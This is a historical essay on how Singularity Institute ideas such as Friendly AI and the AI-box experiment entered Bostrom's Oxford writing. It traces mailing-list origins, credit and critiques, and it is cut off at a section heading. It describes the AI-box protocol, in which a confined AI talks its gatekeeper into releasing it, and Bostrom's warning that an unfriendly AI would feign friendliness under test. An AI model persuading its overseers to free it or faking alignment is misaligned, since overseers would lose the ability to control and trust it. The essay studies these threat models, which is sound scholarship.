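# Singularity Institute and LessWrong Coinages in Oxford Existential-Risk Writing

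## The people, the venues and how credit is judged

Existential-risk research studies events that could destroy humanity or permanently cut off most of its potential. Much of the field's thinking about artificial intelligence reached academic readers through Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford University, and the researchers he gathered there. Between 2001 and 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, and people around the Singularity Institute, the non-profit he co-founded, began circulating five ideas or names that Bostrom and his colleagues later used.

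Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed so that its goals are good for humanity and stay that way. In the AI-box experiment, one person plays a confined AI and tries, by text chat alone, to persuade another to release it. The paperclip maximizer is an imagined, enormously intelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible; who thought of it is disputed. Coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, would have an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better, where those wishes agree. Pascal's mugging is a puzzle in which a stranger promises a vast reward, and a perfectly rational person seems obliged to pay him, however improbable the reward is.

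### Yudkowsky's institute and Bostrom's

According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) dates from 27 July 2000. It originally aimed to build advanced AI safely. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, report that it later stopped trying to build or hasten such a system and focused on the dangers it would pose, though they cannot say exactly when this changed. They also report that Yudkowsky considers most of what he wrote before 2002 obsolete. The oldest of the five ideas dates from just before that cut-off. In January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI (2013) explained that Singularity University, a separate organisation, had acquired the institute's conference, the Singularity Summit, and that a new name would stop people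 confusing the two organisations.

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. The fullest account of it is the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), written by an insider who warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. Sandberg recalls that in the early years FHI paid only three researchers besides its director, and that all of them felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic work. Sometimes that meant working on less relevant topics to bring in money. Faculty members from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels. Yudkowsky had no such panel to satisfy, which is one reason his ideas tended to appear first as web pages and posts, and the Oxford versions as articles.

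The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed on 16 April 2024. Its closing statement attributes this to the Faculty of Philosophy, which froze fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. In the final report, Sandberg lists concepts "originally invented at FHI", among them existential risk, astronomical waste and information hazards. None of the five ideas is on the list by name, although it ends with unspecified "concepts in technical AI safety". The list needs some care, since Bostrom published a paper on existential risks in 2002, three years before FHI was founded.

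Bostrom and Yudkowsky knew each other's work well. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks and wrote a chapter for the book of that name, which Bostrom co-edited. They later wrote a handbook chapter together, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. So when an Oxford paper leaves Yudkowsky out, its author had very probably still heard of him.

### Two mailing lists and two blogs

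Their oldest shared venue was the Extropians list, an email list that opened in 1991 for followers of extropianism, a movement that expected technology to give people indefinite lifespans and greater mental powers. Ideas that subscribers aired there later appeared in the public writing of both Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, which announced a list of his own, Yudkowsky (1999) fondly described the Extropians list as clever people "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock", but complained, among other things, that subscribers spent too little time on what to do now.

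Next came SL4, short for Shock Level 4, the top of a scale Yudkowsky used for how startling a future technology would be to a given listener. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, an early subscriber remembers it splitting off from the Extropians list so that people could talk coherently about the most shocking material. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, told the Extropians that SL4 was a "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" one, and that it preferred advanced topics to going over the basics again. The chat he was advertising ran on a server lent by the Extropy Institute, which suggests the two groups were still close.

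Overcoming Bias, a group blog about mistakes in reasoning, published its first posts on 20 November 2006, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Overcoming Bias*. According to a report from three days later, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), the blog was part of FHI, and the people who launched it included Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Sandberg also counts it as FHI outreach. According to the blog itself, a few dozen people contributed, but Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts until Yudkowsky left in early 2009 for a new sister blog, LessWrong. For a little over two years, then, a post by Yudkowsky could be both Oxford outreach and the private opinion of someone from the Singularity Institute.

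People cited one another differently in these places. Mailing-list subscribers answered one another by quoting a few lines of a message and typing underneath. When they referred to something elsewhere, the reference could be very vague. Arctic Fox (2001), replying to an Extropians thread about making HAL your pal, said that the recent SL4 archives contained discussions of open-source AI and of how SIAI should handle the media. He linked only to the current archive, with no author, subject line or date. Such a link was acceptable among people who had all read the same messages that month, but twenty years later it is nearly useless for finding out who said what.

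Blog posts are easier to trace, because each has an author, a date and a fixed address, though an author can still edit or move a post. A journal article has page numbers, a reference list and copies in libraries, and later scholars find it through other people's reference lists. This biases credit toward journal articles. Burden et al., for instance, present the paperclip scenario as one that Bostrom describes, as a historian working from published papers naturally would.

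The lists are harder to search than their age alone would suggest. Subscribers to the Extropians list had agreed to keep its early messages private, and the later archive sat on a website whose settings blocked search engines until a reader put up an open copy. An idea could have circulated on the list in 1995 and left no public trace, so the idea behind a term may well be older than the earliest dated text that uses it.

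Later accounts do not fill the gap very reliably, even on simple points. The SIAI timeline dates the first SL4 email to 6 February 2000, but LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* dates Yudkowsky's creation of the list to around 2001. Burden et al. date MIRI's name change to 2012, but MIRI announced it in January 2013. An error of a year hardly matters in these cases, but it would matter a great deal in deciding which of two people mentioned paperclips first if both did so in the same year.

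Two convenient labels, "LessWrong coinages" and "FHI", also do not fit the dates. LessWrong opened in 2009, but all five ideas were in circulation by 2007. The first label is an easy mistake because Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias moved to LessWrong, so readers now find posts from 2007 there. The Oxford paper that matters most to the early cases appeared in 2003, two years before FHI was founded, when Bostrom's address was the Philosophy Faculty at 10 Merton Street. FHI's own publications page nevertheless lists the paper, with the title and page numbers of an anthology that reprinted it.

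### Bostrom's 2003 paper

Three of the five cases, Friendly AI, the AI box and the paperclips, involve one short paper, Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). It took up only six pages of a conference volume on decision making in humans and machines, and Bostrom called it a "cartoonish sketch".

Bostrom argues that a machine far more intelligent than people would be unlike any earlier technology. It could invent things faster than humans, might arrive within days of the first AI of roughly human ability, and need not have anything like human motives. The first such machine would probably have no rival and could block any attempt to stop it, so the goal its makers give it at the outset matters a great deal. Bostrom wants that goal to be friendliness. He thinks a friendly machine would stay friendly because it would judge any new goal by its present one, and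 switching would make the present goal less likely to be achieved. He also suggests that people could ask the machine how they themselves would evaluate an outcome after very long and careful thought. Readers who know his later work may be surprised that he concludes people should build superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, because it could then protect humanity from other dangers, such as nanotechnology in war.

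The text of the paper on Bostrom's website is marked "slightly revised", with no indication of what changed or when. An older PDF lacks that note and has almost the same body. The current text corrects "perseveres memory" to "preserves memory", but a worse slip in the opening definition remains in both versions. The web addresses in the reference list also differ. Those in the PDF lead to SIAI's old site and an earlier home of Yudkowsky's essays, while those in the current text lead to MIRI's site and Yudkowsky's present one. Somebody therefore edited the references years after publication, very probably after the institute changed its name. None of this suggests that Bostrom altered the argument, and the two versions agree on every passage that concerns the five ideas. But anyone whose argument depends on a single word, or on whether a particular note was there in 2003, would need to check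 the printed volume.

### Superintelligence, utility and expected utility

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best humans at nearly everything, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. The definition doesn't specify what the intellect is made of. It excludes the computer Deep Blue, which was good only at chess, as well as corporations and the scientific community, which Bostrom thinks are too loosely joined to count as single intellects.

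A utility function is a rule that assigns a number to every outcome according to how much an agent values it. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome given the act) × U(outcome)

Suppose an act has a one-in-ten chance of an outcome worth 50 and otherwise yields nothing. Its expected utility is 5, so an agent that maximizes expected utility will choose it over a certain outcome worth 4. The paperclip maximizer is such an agent, with a utility function that counts paperclips. Pascal's mugging exploits the fact that expected utility multiplies value by probability, so a big enough reward can make up for any probability above zero, however small. Burden et al. note that writers on AI risk in the 2000s relied heavily on this model of a rational agent, and that humans, though intelligent, do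 not obviously behave that way. They think it is unclear whether a superintelligence would.

### Three questions and four grades of credit

To trace an idea from a mailing list into an Oxford paper is to ask three things about it. What is the earliest attested use, meaning the oldest dated text that contains the term or the example? What did the Oxford author reframe, that is, use to make a different point, perhaps in the very same words? And whom did he credit? Answers to the last question fall into four grades:

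- named in the text, where a reader of the main argument meets the originator's name beside the idea
- named in a note, where the name appears only in a footnote or an entry in the references
- cited only for another point, where the author refers to the originator somewhere in the work, but not for this idea
- not named

The grades describe what is on the page, and they need to be read against each publication's habits. Bostrom's 2003 paper names no cited author in its running text. It credits Kurzweil, Drexler and Vinge only in notes, so Yudkowsky's note puts him level with everyone else. A citation for some other point proves that the author knew the person's work, but not that he knew where this idea came from. A lack of any credit is the hardest to interpret, because the author may have thought of the idea independently or met it on a mailing list where nobody remembered whose it was.

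Credit is also due for different kinds of contribution, which the word "coined" blurs together. A person may name a thing, invent the example that makes it vivid, or make the argument that the example serves. In the case of the technological singularity, the name and the argument came from different people. Burden et al. report that the mathematician John von Neumann used the word in the 1950s for a point at which progress becomes incomprehensibly fast. The statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than humans at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay drew on Good and made the word popular. When Bostrom mentioned the singularity hypothesis in 2003, he cited Vinge and a later discussion of Vinge, but neither von Neumann nor Good. That hardly counts as concealment, since he cited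 the text through which his readers were likely to know the idea. Similarly, one person could have invented the paperclip example, another could have been the first to argue that a brilliant machine might have a pointless goal, and a third could have come up with the phrase "paperclip maximizer".

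## Friendly AI

Yudkowsky coined the term Friendly AI, but others, including Bostrom, had the underlying worry before he did. In December 1998 they argued on the Extropians list about whether a superintelligence would behave morally of its own accord. Yudkowsky (1998) was inclined to rely on this, reasoning that if some course of action really was moral, minds far beyond ours would recognize it and act accordingly. Bostrom answered that he was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral". He pointed out that some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and he saw no reason why wickedness should become impossible above a certain level of intelligence. He thought the builders should give the machine a moral system, which Yudkowsky called "exactly the wrong answer". Bostrom (1998) replied that a superintelligence could work out what people mean by words like "good"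 and "right", and how they intended them to apply in particular cases.

Almost five years before his 2003 paper, Bostrom already held its central claim, that the makers of a superintelligence have to choose its values. He therefore didn't take this claim from Yudkowsky, though he may have taken other ideas from him later.

### From a mailing-list thread to a book

By March 2000 Yudkowsky was much less sure of himself. He called AI motivations "a coinflip", meaning the machines might be nice or might wipe everyone out. He thought nobody could coerce a sufficiently advanced mind, not even the person who wrote its source code, and nobody knew whether such a mind would acquire its own motives or keep the ones it started with.

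In early September, a thread on the Extropians list titled "Why would AI want to be friendly?" used "friendly" in its everyday sense. One subscriber thought Yudkowsky believed that an AI would be friendly to people who were friendly to it. Yudkowsky called this anthropomorphic, because an AI has no built-in urge to return a favour. He still wanted programmers to be on good terms with their AI, because they would then tell it the truth and honestly try to help it understand, and he thought nobody could build a coherent mind otherwise.

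The earliest attested use of the capitalised term is in a post of 14 September 2000, in which Yudkowsky told the list that at some point he would have to drop everything and write a web page "specifically about Friendly AI". He didn't explain the phrase, so he probably expected readers to know it already. It may have started on SL4. That autumn, Yudkowsky reported that he had been trading comments on Friendly AI there with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. When a subscriber asked at the end of September precisely what "friendly" meant, Yudkowsky quoted a work in progress. Friendly behaviour would avoid destroying or modifying any sentient being without its permission, and would try to fulfil any legitimate request after checking for unintended consequences.

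In November Yudkowsky admitted that he had been "somewhat cavalier" about Friendly AI, mostly because he had assumed, as he did in the 1998 argument, that morality was objective. He had moved considerably closer to Bostrom's view, though nothing in these posts shows that Bostrom persuaded him.

Yudkowsky began the web page as a small part of a longer paper, *Coding a Transhuman AI*. By April 2001, when he announced a draft for comment in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001), it had grown to 740 kilobytes, more than twice the length of the rest of that paper, which was 360. A short popular introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), appeared on KurzweilAI.net on 3 May, and version 1.0 of the full work followed on 15 June.

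### What the capital letter is for

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defines Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition covers every system beyond that point, including ones far more intelligent than people, so it rules out any method that works only because the AI is still limited or believes something false. Such a method would fail once the AI improved.

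Yudkowsky uses "Friendly" for outward behaviour that a person would roughly call friendly. He says the term doesn't imply copying the human friendship instincts, so a Friendly AI, unlike a friendly person, might have no warmth towards people. Pleasant manners don't make an AI Friendly either, and a charming machine could be thoroughly unFriendly (his spelling).

Yudkowsky still relies on the everyday meaning of "friendly" to show that there is something to aim at. A sceptic might object that an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, could turn the whole solar system into computer hardware and kill everybody. Yudkowsky replies that the objection has force only because everyone who hears it, including the sceptic, already knows that such an outcome is unfriendly. This reply works well for catastrophes but is less helpful for choosing between two futures that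 different decent people would each call good, a question Yudkowsky mostly left for later.

His book is mainly about how to build such a system, which he divides into three problems. Friendship content is getting a particular decision right. Friendship acquisition is building an AI that can learn what is right, and friendship structure is building an AI that wants to learn it. He thought only structure was unique to Friendly AI, because any AI project has to deal with acquiring and correcting knowledge. Structure also makes mistakes in the other two less serious. Programmers are nearly certain to make some, and an AI that wants to be Friendly will help find and fix them.

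*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) distinguishes the aim from the engineering: "Friendliness is the end; FAI theory is the means." It compares describing Friendliness to explaining why you want to fly to London, and describing Friendly AI theory to explaining how a Boeing 747 works. By then Yudkowsky had divided the engineering differently, into three tasks: keeping an "abstract invariant" (here, the system's ultimate aim) unchanged while the system rewrites itself, choosing something nice for the AI to do, and designing a framework in which the invariant doesn't happen to wipe out the human species.

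He called the last of these the hard part and considered preserving the invariant "relatively straightforward" in theory. In his example, an AI trained to make humans smile keeps its goal through every rewrite and, as a result, covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

### Supergoals, subgoals and self-modification

*Creating Friendly AI* (2001) starts from two kinds of goal. The system values a supergoal for its own sake. It values a subgoal only because it predicts that the subgoal will lead to something else it wants, as when someone opens a car door to drive to work.

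Yudkowsky gives a small worked example. Suppose the desirability of doing A is 23.75 and the desirability of not doing it is 8.94. The advantage of A is then 14.81. If an event E has an 83 per cent chance of leading to A, E inherits a desirability of

0.83 × 14.81 = 12.29

Now suppose one of A's expected results becomes less valuable, and A's advantage drops to 10.06. This lowers E's desirability to 8.35. Nobody has to revise E separately, because it never had any value of its own. With unlimited computing power, the system could do without subgoals and judge each possible action only by how well it would serve the supergoals.

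This is why Yudkowsky regarded a subgoal taking over a supergoal as a bug in the code. He compared it to pulling out the bottom block of a tower to use as the top one. In the September 2000 post, he had applied the same idea to an AI whose goal was to be friendly to humans. He wrote that if people got in its way, it would remove the interference and leave the people alone, since removing them would be "a subgoal stomping on a supergoal". He added that the AI would of course invent nanotechnology and become independent of human interference.

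Yudkowsky thinks that locking the code for an AI's supergoal, as many people would instinctively do, is hopeless against a mind that understands its own source code. He writes, "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." In his view, the AI itself has to regard a bad change to its supergoal as bad. His example is Gandhi, who was free to become evil but didn't, because he cared about people and becoming evil would have hurt them. A Friendly AI would likewise count its own goal system as a means to Friendly results, so wrecking that system would be an unFriendly act.

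He uses related reasoning to argue that an AI would not alter itself to feel permanently satisfied. The system ranks its options by how far each would fulfil its current supergoals, not by whether a future version of itself would report being satisfied.

However, Yudkowsky did not want the goal frozen in its first wording. The AI was to treat its current statement of the supergoal as a possibly inaccurate description of something outside itself, so it could accept what he calls legitimate changes. Much of the book addresses the hard question of which changes are legitimate.

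### Bostrom's top goal

In 2003 Bostrom wrote that the top goal of a superintelligence "should be friendliness", and cited *Creating Friendly AI* in a note. This counts as "named in a note" on the four grades of credit. Bostrom writes "friendliness" in lower case, and the full phrase "Friendly AI" appears only in the title in the reference list. He uses the word interchangeably with "philanthropic values", and later writes of "the supergoal of philanthropy".

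Bostrom mildly reframes the term "Friendly AI." Yudkowsky used it for an engineering problem, mostly that of making an AI that wants to learn. Bostrom uses "friendliness" as the name of a value and leaves how to understand and implement it for further consideration. He is more interested in who benefits. He says all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share, and he warns against a machine that serves only its creators or whoever commissioned it.

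Bostrom calls it "elementary" that a superintelligence with a friendly top goal would not deliberately give it up, and he cites nobody for the argument. For example, suppose an agent values only X, at 1. X has a 90 per cent chance of coming about if the agent keeps that goal, and a 10 per cent chance if it changes itself to want Y instead. By its current values, keeping the goal has an expected value of 0.9 and changing it has an expected value of 0.1, so the agent keeps it.

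The argument has close relatives in the book that Bostrom had cited a paragraph earlier:

| Point | Yudkowsky, 2001 | Bostrom, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration | Gandhi would not choose to become evil, because people would be hurt | A true friend wants to go on caring about you |
| Which goals decide | The current supergoals, not those of an imagined future system | The goals held at the time of the choice |
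| Humans | No clear way to point to the level where their supergoals are | Often no obvious way to identify their top goal |
| Change of goal | Legitimate changes are possible | Deliberate change is generally irrational |

Bostrom also uses the word "supergoal" twice, and Yudkowsky had been using it on the Extropians list since at least September 2000, so Bostrom had probably met the argument in Yudkowsky's writing. But he could easily have reached it on his own, because the step from "agents choose by their present goals" to "agents protect their present goals" is short for a philosopher who knew decision theory. That may be all he meant by "elementary". The right grade for this argument is "cited only for another point".

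The two versions also lead to different advice. Bostrom says that his reasoning applies to a mind with an explicit, clearly identified top goal, which he considers a good reason to build a superintelligence that way. Yudkowsky had written in 2000 that his design at the time had no low-level goal objects, and that a "crystalline" system that did "could easily be dangerous". By Bostrom's reasoning, a machine would keep whatever top goal it had, even one the programmers got wrong, whereas Yudkowsky was trying to leave room for repairs. Bostrom was careful to claim only that the machine wouldn't *deliberately* drop its friendliness; faulty code might still cause it to.

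Bostrom's reference list also dates *Creating Friendly AI* to 2003, although the work is dated 15 June 2001. The current web text of Bostrom's paper still gives 2003, even though it now links to a copy with 2001 on the first page. He gives no reason for the date. The most likely explanation is that he was citing a website in 2003 and put down the year he consulted it. A reader who relies on the reference list will think that the two works came out in the same year, and will miss that the passages in the table's middle column came first.

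### Hibbard's objections

People who worried about superintelligence did not all agree that Friendly AI was the answer, even on Yudkowsky's own mailing list, though a reader who knew the subject only from Bostrom's note might suppose they did. On 9 May 2003, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, criticized both the book and the short design guidelines that the Singularity Institute had drawn from it in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard 2003). He had a rival proposal, in which machines would learn to value human happiness. Yudkowsky replied point by point the next day.

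Hibbard's main complaint was about politics. Yudkowsky had written that any rules Congress adopted would probably be unworkable, and that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were most likely to handle Friendliness well. Hibbard thought the researchers would have little say. Corporations and governments would own the most powerful machines and give them their own values, which were profit for corporations and political and military power for governments. He thought only a public movement, with a government agency to monitor AI development, could force these owners to protect everybody else.

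Yudkowsky answered that the real danger was accident. He listed and rejected six assumptions behind Hibbard's politics, among them that AIs are tools, that everyone's AI improves at roughly the same rate, and that a government worker could look at a design and tell whether it was safe. If one AI could improve itself to superintelligence very quickly, as he believed, ordinary regulation would not work. Goertzel thought much of the dispute was about how fast this would happen, and he was probably right.

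But Yudkowsky also claimed that anyone who understood enough to build a Friendly AI would hardly use it for something so "small and mean" as private gain. This is the weak part of his reply, because he no longer assumed that great intelligence would make a machine good but assumed something very similar about programmers. Bostrom's paper of the same year is closer to Hibbard here, since it treats a machine built to serve a select group as a risk in its own right.

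Yudkowsky conceded more on the theory itself. Hibbard pointed out that the guidelines relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, so a wealthy organisation could define them to suit itself. "Yes, I know," Yudkowsky wrote, and called his book "confessedly incomplete". He said a finished theory would have to describe everything in terms of things that physically exist, information reaching the AI's senses, and computations the AI knows how to perform. Hibbard also objected that applying the book's full definition of Friendliness took a deep knowledge of most human minds, so only a superintelligent AI could do it, which left open what would guide the AI until then. Yudkowsky replied that a young AI should not be acting in the real world, and that if it had to, it might as well do what its programmer told it. He agreed that the theory would remain unfinished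 until it specified how to teach the AI.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky did not agree on the nature of intelligence. Hibbard said that Bayesian reasoning, which revises probabilities as evidence comes in, was not enough without sensory experience and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Yudkowsky answered that reinforcement learning emerges from Bayesian reasoning, and compared non-Bayesian reasoning to a perpetual motion machine. Hibbard had objected that the Bayesian model was incomplete, but he had not proposed non-Bayesian reasoning.

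Hibbard returned to the subject in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), after Yudkowsky's 2004 paper. He welcomed the removal of the undefined terms, but thought the politics and the problem of the AI's early values were as unsettled as before. He also took the smiley-face example as a dig at proposals like his own, and protested that a superintelligence would surely be able to tell a person from a drawing. That is true, but an AI that knew the difference could still make smiley faces if its training had left it valuing them.

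The Institute was now talking of a mathematical proof that an AI's primary goal would stay invariant however much the AI rewrote itself. Hibbard's newest objection relied on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. In that form, the objection fails, since the existence of some unprovable truths doesn't make this particular one unprovable. But it had some merit, and MIRI's researchers later spent years on a related difficulty, the Löbian obstacle. A system that reasons by formal proof has trouble establishing that a successor using the same rules of proof is trustworthy, so keeping the goal constant was less straightforward than Yudkowsky had said in 2004.

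### From Friendly AI to the control problem

The term reached its widest academic readership through Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky describes the challenge as choosing a powerful optimization process with the right target. He capitalizes "Friendly" so that readers won't confuse his term with the ordinary word. He also restates the goal-preservation argument that an AI with access to its own code could change its motives, but that this ability gives it no motive to do so, just as he would refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder. He cites Hibbard's proposal as an example of how a well-meant design could go wrong.

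The chapter made Friendly AI much easier to cite. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig refer readers to it for more on the idea in their standard AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Bostrom had mentioned the term in a footnote in 2003, and as an editor he gave Yudkowsky, who coined it, a chapter to explain it.

The chapter that Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote together is more restrained. The abstract to their 2011 draft uses no special term for the aim, describing it as ensuring that AIs more intelligent than humans "use their advanced intelligence for good rather than ill". In the last part they ask how to build an AI that turns out more ethical than its makers. Yudkowsky had set himself that standard ten years earlier, when he wrote that a truly perfect Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was.

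In Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), "friendly" is again mostly an ordinary adjective. He warns, for instance, that good behaviour under test proves little, because an unfriendly AI would have every reason to act friendly until it was strong enough to stop pretending. He now calls the overall problem the "control problem", meaning how a project can make sure that the superintelligence it builds will do what the project wants. He divides the possible answers into capability control, which limits what the system can do, for instance by confining it, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants and includes most of what had been called Friendly AI.

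The change of name altered the subject in two ways. Friendly AI was by definition good for humanity, but a project could solve the control problem and then use its obedient superintelligence to enrich its owners or rule everyone else. The new subject also included capability control, which relied on restraints that Yudkowsky had refused to rely on in 2001, when he wrote that constraining the goal system could never ensure Friendliness. The two men differed little on this point, since Bostrom regarded capability control as a temporary measure at best.

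Bostrom credits Yudkowsky in the main text of *Superintelligence*, most prominently for coherent extrapolated volition. He uses the name "goal-content integrity" for the argument that an agent will protect its goals, which he had called elementary in 2003. He lists it among the aims that almost any intelligent agent would adopt as a means to its ends, and for these ideas he cites the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who had written about them in 2007 and 2008.

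## The AI-box experiment

People kept proposing to Yudkowsky that a superintelligent AI be confined to a sealed computer, connected to the outside world only by a text channel to its programmers, who would release it once they were convinced it was safe. Yudkowsky did not trust restraints on such a machine, and in 2002 he tried to change these people's minds by playing the AI himself. A year later Bostrom cited the results as experimental evidence.

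### Confinement before 2002

The idea of confining a program is much older than Yudkowsky's experiment. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described what he called the confinement problem, which is how to run a program so that it cannot pass information to anyone except the user who called it. He had ordinary software in mind, such as a service program that leaks its customer's data. He pointed out that a program could leak data indirectly, for instance by varying how heavily it used the machine while another program measured the load.

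Vernor Vinge applied the idea to superhuman AI in his 1993 essay on the singularity. He reported that Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology writer, thought people could confine such machines and examine their results safely. Vinge called this impractical, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his guards would eventually escape. Bostrom's 2003 paper cites both men, but not on this point.

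Others had proposed boxing an AI, and doubted that it would work, before Yudkowsky devised a way to act out the argument. He opened his announcement of the experiment, sent to the Extropians list on 6 July 2002, with two imaginary people arguing about boxing, and asked subscribers whether the argument sounded familiar.

### Russell and McFadzean

*AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002) opens with an imaginary argument in which one person insists that no AI could talk him into releasing it, since he could always say no. The other proposes a test. They will meet in a private chat channel for at least two hours, with the proposer playing the AI and the skeptic playing the gatekeeper. If the gatekeeper does not release the AI, the proposer will pay him 10 dollars.

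Yudkowsky had by then done this twice, playing the AI both times. The gatekeepers were Nathan Russell in March 2002, for a stake of 10 dollars, and David McFadzean in July, for 20 dollars. Both men let him out. According to Yudkowsky's later account, McFadzean knew what Russell had done, thought it proved nothing, and was still sure nobody could persuade him.

The second conversation, with McFadzean, lasted about four hours, longer than the two that people tend to associate with the experiment. Yudkowsky gave the figure when a subscriber marvelled that two hours had been enough. Two hours was the minimum time a gatekeeper had to listen, and the AI's player could continue for as long as the gatekeeper was willing to stay.

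### A protocol written afterwards

The players had agreed on only two rules before these trials, secrecy and the minimum time. After the second trial, Yudkowsky wrote a web page with a much fuller protocol for anyone who wanted to try the experiment.

The AI's player may not offer or threaten anything in the real world, and the only money involved is the agreed stake. The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking him into typing the right words does not count, and neither does getting him to make a security mistake that a real AI could exploit. Otherwise the AI's player may argue as dishonestly as he likes.

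The gatekeeper must stay and talk for the minimum time, but he can resist by any means, including flat refusal and dropping out of character. He plays someone with the power and the right to release the AI, so he cannot refer the decision to a committee or consult friends. If he asks the AI for something, both players assume the AI has delivered it, and the AI's player decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs on the AI. The gatekeeper settles disputes about the rules. Afterwards neither player may reveal anything but the outcome, unless both consent.

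This protocol does not describe the conditions of the two trials that made the experiment famous. Yudkowsky says he voluntarily followed the AI's half of the protocol both times, but wishes he had thought to specify the gatekeeper's half earlier. The conversations are secret, so readers have to take his word that he followed the AI's half.

He suggested that the players announce the trial and the stake on a public forum beforehand, and that a gatekeeper who releases the AI report it himself, with a digital signature if he has one. These safeguards make it harder for a player to hide a trial that went badly or for the AI's player to claim a false win, but they don't show why the gatekeeper gave in.

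### What Yudkowsky thought he had shown

One subscriber, Michael Wiik, called the exercise ridiculous and asked what it could prove, since the person playing the AI might lie, even when agreeing to the rules. Yudkowsky replied that the AI's player could not break the rules without the gatekeeper's consent, and that getting such consent would itself show something. He said people kept telling him that they would build an AI and keep it in until it convinced them it was Friendly. When he said it could manipulate them, they answered that they couldn't imagine anything it could say that would work on them. "The point of the AI-Box experiment," he wrote, "is to show that they are wrong."

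This is a claim about how well people can predict their own behaviour, so one clear failure is enough to undermine someone who says that failure is unimaginable. It doesn't show how likely a typical gatekeeper is to fail. Yudkowsky also inferred from his own case that if a human can persuade a gatekeeper over a text channel, a much more intelligent mind presumably can too.

Yudkowsky sometimes went further. When another subscriber, Colin Hales, doubted that an AI able to argue its way out would be in the box in the first place, Yudkowsky mostly agreed. He added that proposals for larger boxes, such as a sealed laboratory, would be moot if someone could "clearly demonstrate" that humans can't keep the AI in. The two trials fell short of that, showing at most that two particular people with very little to lose had not kept a human in.

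Anders Sandberg, who later joined FHI, suggested running the experiment as a role-playing scenario, with a committee of gatekeepers and a setting that gave them stronger reasons to keep the AI in. He thought he might try it with his own gaming group but worried that they would be too easy to fool. Yudkowsky was interested but wanted him to label any results as role-playing. Yudkowsky wrote that a good game gives both sides a fair chance, whereas in the experiment it would have been a legitimate result if the AI's player had no chance. This exchange took place ten years before Sandberg and Bostrom published a paper that cites the experiment.

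Hal Finney, a cryptographic programmer on the list, was impressed but doubted how committed the gatekeepers had been. They had said they were firm, but he asked what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds, and why they wanted to keep the AI in at all. He proposed that other people question the gatekeeper in public beforehand. Yudkowsky promised to suggest this next time and added the proposal to his page.

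Yudkowsky refused to let the list see the conversations because he thought readers would look at a transcript and say that *they* wouldn't have fallen for it. Secrecy makes sense if the purpose is to unsettle overconfident people, but it seriously weakens the result as evidence, because it makes it hard to rule out the most important alternative explanation, that the gatekeeper just didn't care very much.

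Yudkowsky acknowledged on the page that he sometimes called the AI-box exercise an experiment or a simulation, but he said the results were "strictly anecdotal evidence" and left readers to decide whether that was better than no evidence.

### Three more trials and two losses

Yudkowsky ran three more trials that he never added to the page. By his own account, published in 2008, people had started offering him thousands of dollars, in one case $5,000, if he could persuade them. His stated policy had been to play only against people who really advocated boxing and said they could not imagine even a superhuman AI persuading them. The new challengers seemed only curious, but the money tempted him, and he accepted after checking they could afford to lose it. He won the first trial and lost the next two, then stopped because, he said, he disliked what losing did to him.

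Yudkowsky therefore secured his release in three of five trials, but the stakes differed. In 2002, a gatekeeper who released the AI gave up a payment of 10 or 20 dollars. In the later trials, a gatekeeper who did so had to pay a large sum of his own money.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who worked with both the Singularity Institute and FHI, was the gatekeeper who lost in the third trial. He has said that he went in intending to be indifferent to the money, and he doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win, whether money or status. After the trial, he still favoured boxing as one safeguard among several.

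Five conversations are too few to show whether the two losses were the more realistic trials. Real gatekeepers would have far more at stake than 5,000 dollars, but Shulman thought real stakes would push gatekeepers in both directions. The bet also has no counterpart in the story, where a gatekeeper might honestly conclude that he should release the AI.

### "Some preliminary experimental evidence"

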